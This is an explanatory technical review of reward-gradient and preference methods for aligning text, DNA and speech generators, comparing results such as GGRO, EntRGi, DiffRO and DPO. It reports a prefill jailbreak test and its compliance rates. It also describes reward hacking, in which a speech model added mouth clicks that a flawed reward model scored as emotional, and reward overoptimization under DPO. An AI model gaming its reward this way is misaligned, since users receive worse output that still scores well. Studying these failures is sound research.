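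DNA has only four letters, and its reward can be a neural network, so neither a large vocabulary nor a reward without a gradient gets in the way of backpropagation. Zekri and Boullé (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods*, trained a generator to write 200-letter sequences that strongly activate genes in liver cells, with activity predicted by models rather than measured in cells. Their policy-gradient method reached a predicted activity of 7.55, against 5.61 for DRAKES, an earlier method that backpropagates through Gumbel-softmax. But DRAKES stayed closer to natural DNA. The frequencies of its three-letter combinations had a correlation of 0.887 with those of real sequences, compared with 0.500 for the policy gradient. Without its KL penalty, DRAKES reached an activity of 6.44 and its correlation fell to 0.307, both worse than the policy gradient.

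### Reward gradients while a model is writing

A reward gradient can also guide a language model during generation, with no training at all. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, call their method GGRO. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes normally until it is unsure of the next token, as measured by the entropy of its probabilities.
2. The reward model's gradient shows which token at that position should raise the score most, and GGRO inserts it.
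3. The model continues from there to the next uncertain point.
4. GGRO repeats this a few times for the same stretch of text and keeps the version with the highest reward.

They tested GGRO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward model of the same size. In the safety test, an attacker wrote the opening of a compliant answer to a harmful request. The model then complied 54.0% of the time by itself, 34.3% when the reward model picked the best of 64 answers, and 26.2% with GGRO. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, accuracy was 44.1% for the model by itself, 52.5% with the best of 64 answers, and 54.0% with GGRO.

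The gradient accounts for only part of the gain. When Lin and Zhang removed it and kept the rest, compliance with harmful requests rose from 26% to 38%, but MMLU-Pro accuracy fell only to 52.9%. On exam questions, most of the gain therefore came from rewriting short stretches of text and keeping the best version. Lin and Zhang found token-level gradients from large reward models noisy and sometimes incoherent, so they always take the token that the gradient ranks highest. Drawing a token at random in proportion to the gradient's ranking lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 95% to 89%.

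GGRO took 367 minutes for 100 MMLU-Pro questions, while best-of-64 sampling took 1,293 minutes. On short chat answers, GGRO was slower, taking 252 minutes compared with 201.

Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, studied models that start with every position masked and fill in several at a time. At each step, their method EntRGi adjusts the probabilities at the masked positions along the reward gradient. They describe two sources of error. An average of many embeddings may lie far from any real token, where the reward model's score is unreliable. With straight-through, the reward model sees a real token, but the slope there may be wrong for the average. EntRGi therefore feeds the reward model

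(1 − w) · average embedding + w · sampled token's embedding

where w is the entropy of the position divided by its maximum. In the three-token example, w is 0.94, so a draw of "fine" enters the reward model almost unchanged. When the model is nearly certain, w is close to 0 and the average is close to a real token anyway.

With four samples per prompt on the RewardBench 2 prompts, the best sample's average reward was 2.99 without gradients, 3.95 with plain averages, 3.62 with straight-through and 3.91 with EntRGi. EntRGi came first on two other sets of prompts. Plain averages, which did badly in *GRADE*, do well here, perhaps because the gradient passes only through the reward model and not back through a long chain of generated tokens. Scores from a separate judge model differed much less, ranging from 4.15 without gradients to 4.25 with EntRGi. The judge's scores fell sharply when EntRGi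 took more than four gradient steps at each stage.

EntRGi also handled mismatched vocabularies by ignoring the gradient for tokens that the reward model lacked. The best reward still rose by about one point when only about half of the vocabulary was shared.

Tejaswi and colleagues then trained the model to imitate the guided answers. After the same number of steps, this raised the reward by up to 0.90 more than a policy-gradient method did. Reward gradients reduced the number of queries, as they did for images. But differentiating the reward model takes extra computation, so when measured by running time, the method learned faster in only one of four settings.

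### Speech, where the conditions are better

Some speech generators are language models that produce speech tokens, which other networks convert to audio. A policy gradient would normally need that audio for every sample. In *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system*, Gao, Du and Zhang (2025) instead took the speech tokens directly as input to a reward model built to use the generator's vocabulary. Their method, DiffRO, samples tokens with Gumbel-softmax and backpropagates from the reward, which is the log-probability that a speech recognizer recovers the intended text.

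DiffRO cut the word error rate of CosyVoice 2, an open speech generator, from 1.56% to 0.78% in Mandarin and from 2.75% to 1.89% in English. On a version tuned to particular speakers, DiffRO lowered the error rate for difficult sentences from 7.90% to 5.83%, compared with 6.74% for training on pairs of better and worse recordings. *CosyVoice 3* (2025) adopted DiffRO for its own training.

DiffRO did worse on goals that are vaguer and harder to check than word errors, such as sound quality. When Gao, Du and Zhang rewarded low sound quality as a test of control, the reward model's estimate from the tokens fell from 3.82 to 2.20, but a separate model's score for the actual audio fell only from 3.84 to 3.77. The networks that produce the sound had removed most of the noise encoded in the tokens.

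In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found a more harmful gap when the reward was for emotion. DiffRO learned to add mouth clicks and harsh consonants, which the reward model scored as emotional. Twenty listeners rated its emotional expression at 3.65 out of 5, up from 3.52 for ordinary fine-tuning, but rated its naturalness at 3.61, down from 3.72. The margins of error overlap, so the drop in naturalness is not certain. Retraining the reward model to be less confident and less sensitive to small changes raised the ratings to 3.78 for emotion and 3.81 for naturalness. Wang and colleagues argue that an exact gradient amplifies any flaw in a reward model. That is plausible, but they trained no policy-gradient version against the same reward, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the gradient from that of a weak reward model.

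### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and others introduced in 2023, avoids the problem of sampling by never sampling during training. It starts from the same formula for the ideal tuned model as with image generators, where p is the starting model and α the strength of the KL penalty:

p*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/α) / Z

Solving for the reward gives

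r(x) = α · log(p*(x)/p(x)) + α · log Z

Z is infeasible to compute, but it is the same for two answers to one prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between their rewards. Now put the model in training, q, in place of p*. If people preferred A to B, the loss is

log(1 + exp(−h)), where h = α · log(q(A)/p(A)) − α · log(q(B)/p(B))

This is the loss used to train a reward model, except that the reward is computed from the language model's own probabilities. Every term is differentiable because A and B are fixed texts from the data. Training requires no reward queries, and the only labels are the comparisons.

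At the start, q equals p, so h is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The predicted preference for A reaches 73% when h is 1. With α = 0.1, this requires multiplying the odds of A against B by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A small α therefore lets the model move far from p, though the factor is less extreme than it sounds because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

DPO has a different weakness from the relaxations. Its gradient is exact for its own loss, but *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that no theory guarantees how much a lower loss raises the expected reward.

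### Overoptimization without a separate reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summary comparisons. They used DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of the KL penalty, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the reference summaries. As the models moved away from their starting point, their win rate rose and then fell. The curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had fitted to reinforcement learning also fit these results well. With weak penalties, most models performed best after training on a quarter of the data or less. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, and models trained with IPO deteriorated less than those trained with the other two losses.

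Within a given model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy at ranking held-out pairs was clearly related to the quality of the summaries. Correcting for length changed when the decline in quality occurred but did not prevent it.

An example with three possible answers, A, B and C, shows what can go wrong. Suppose A and B start out equally likely, one person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared C with either. The loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, so it is lowest when the two remain equal. That is true whether the model gives them 50% each or gives them 0.1% each and C 99.8%. The data contain no evidence about whether C is a good answer or gibberish. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single comparison in an artificial task and saw it shift substantial probability to sequences outside the data. In real language models, the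 probabilities of the preferred answers also fall during training. This isn't always harmful, since the summaries at first improved while it happened.

Reinforcement learning would sample C as soon as it became likely, and a reasonable reward would then make it less likely. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports a comparison that fits this account. It trained a language model to produce audio settings in a strict format. Its GRPO models followed the format every time, even with no KL penalty, because each violation received a reward of −1. DPO failed when the KL penalty was weak. But a broken format is unusually easy to detect, and a reward model that overrates gibberish would not provide the same protection.

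*Humanline* (2025) summarizes broader comparisons showing that training on fresh samples can reach higher quality than training on a fixed dataset, but takes more time and computation and is less stable. DPO closes much, but not all, of the gap with PPO if it uses new samples from the current model with new preference labels. PPO does about as well as DPO when both use fixed data, so the fresh samples seem to matter more than the choice between the two losses.

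### Why policy gradients remain common

The clearest reason policy gradients are still used is that they work with more kinds of rewards. Much of the recent training of language models uses tests, proof checkers and graders that return only a score. These rewards have no gradient to backpropagate, and improving Gumbel-softmax would not give them one.

High variance is also less of a problem than one would expect from the theory. Nel cites 2024 work by Arash Ahmadian and others, who found that simple variants of REINFORCE can match or beat PPO on language models. They argue that a pretrained model starts close enough to good answers that the noise stays manageable. The object detectors of Susano Pinto and colleagues depended on the same advantage.

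The evidence is less settled for differentiable rewards. The reward gradient beat the methods it was compared with on movie reviews, but not on predicted DNA activity. In speech, it worked well for rewards based on recognition accuracy and less well for those based on emotion. None of these experiments used human judges to compare it with a well-tuned policy gradient on long answers. Gradients can pass through text, but it is too early to say that researchers are missing out by not using them.

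A compromise is to use the policy gradient to determine which answers to reinforce, and the reward gradient only to divide credit among the tokens in each answer. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives more weight to tokens where the update points in the direction that the reward gradient favors, while keeping the answer's average credit and its sign unchanged. A noisy reward gradient can then misdivide the credit within an answer, but it can't turn a penalty into a reward. The method beat GRPO in all four settings tested, across two model families.
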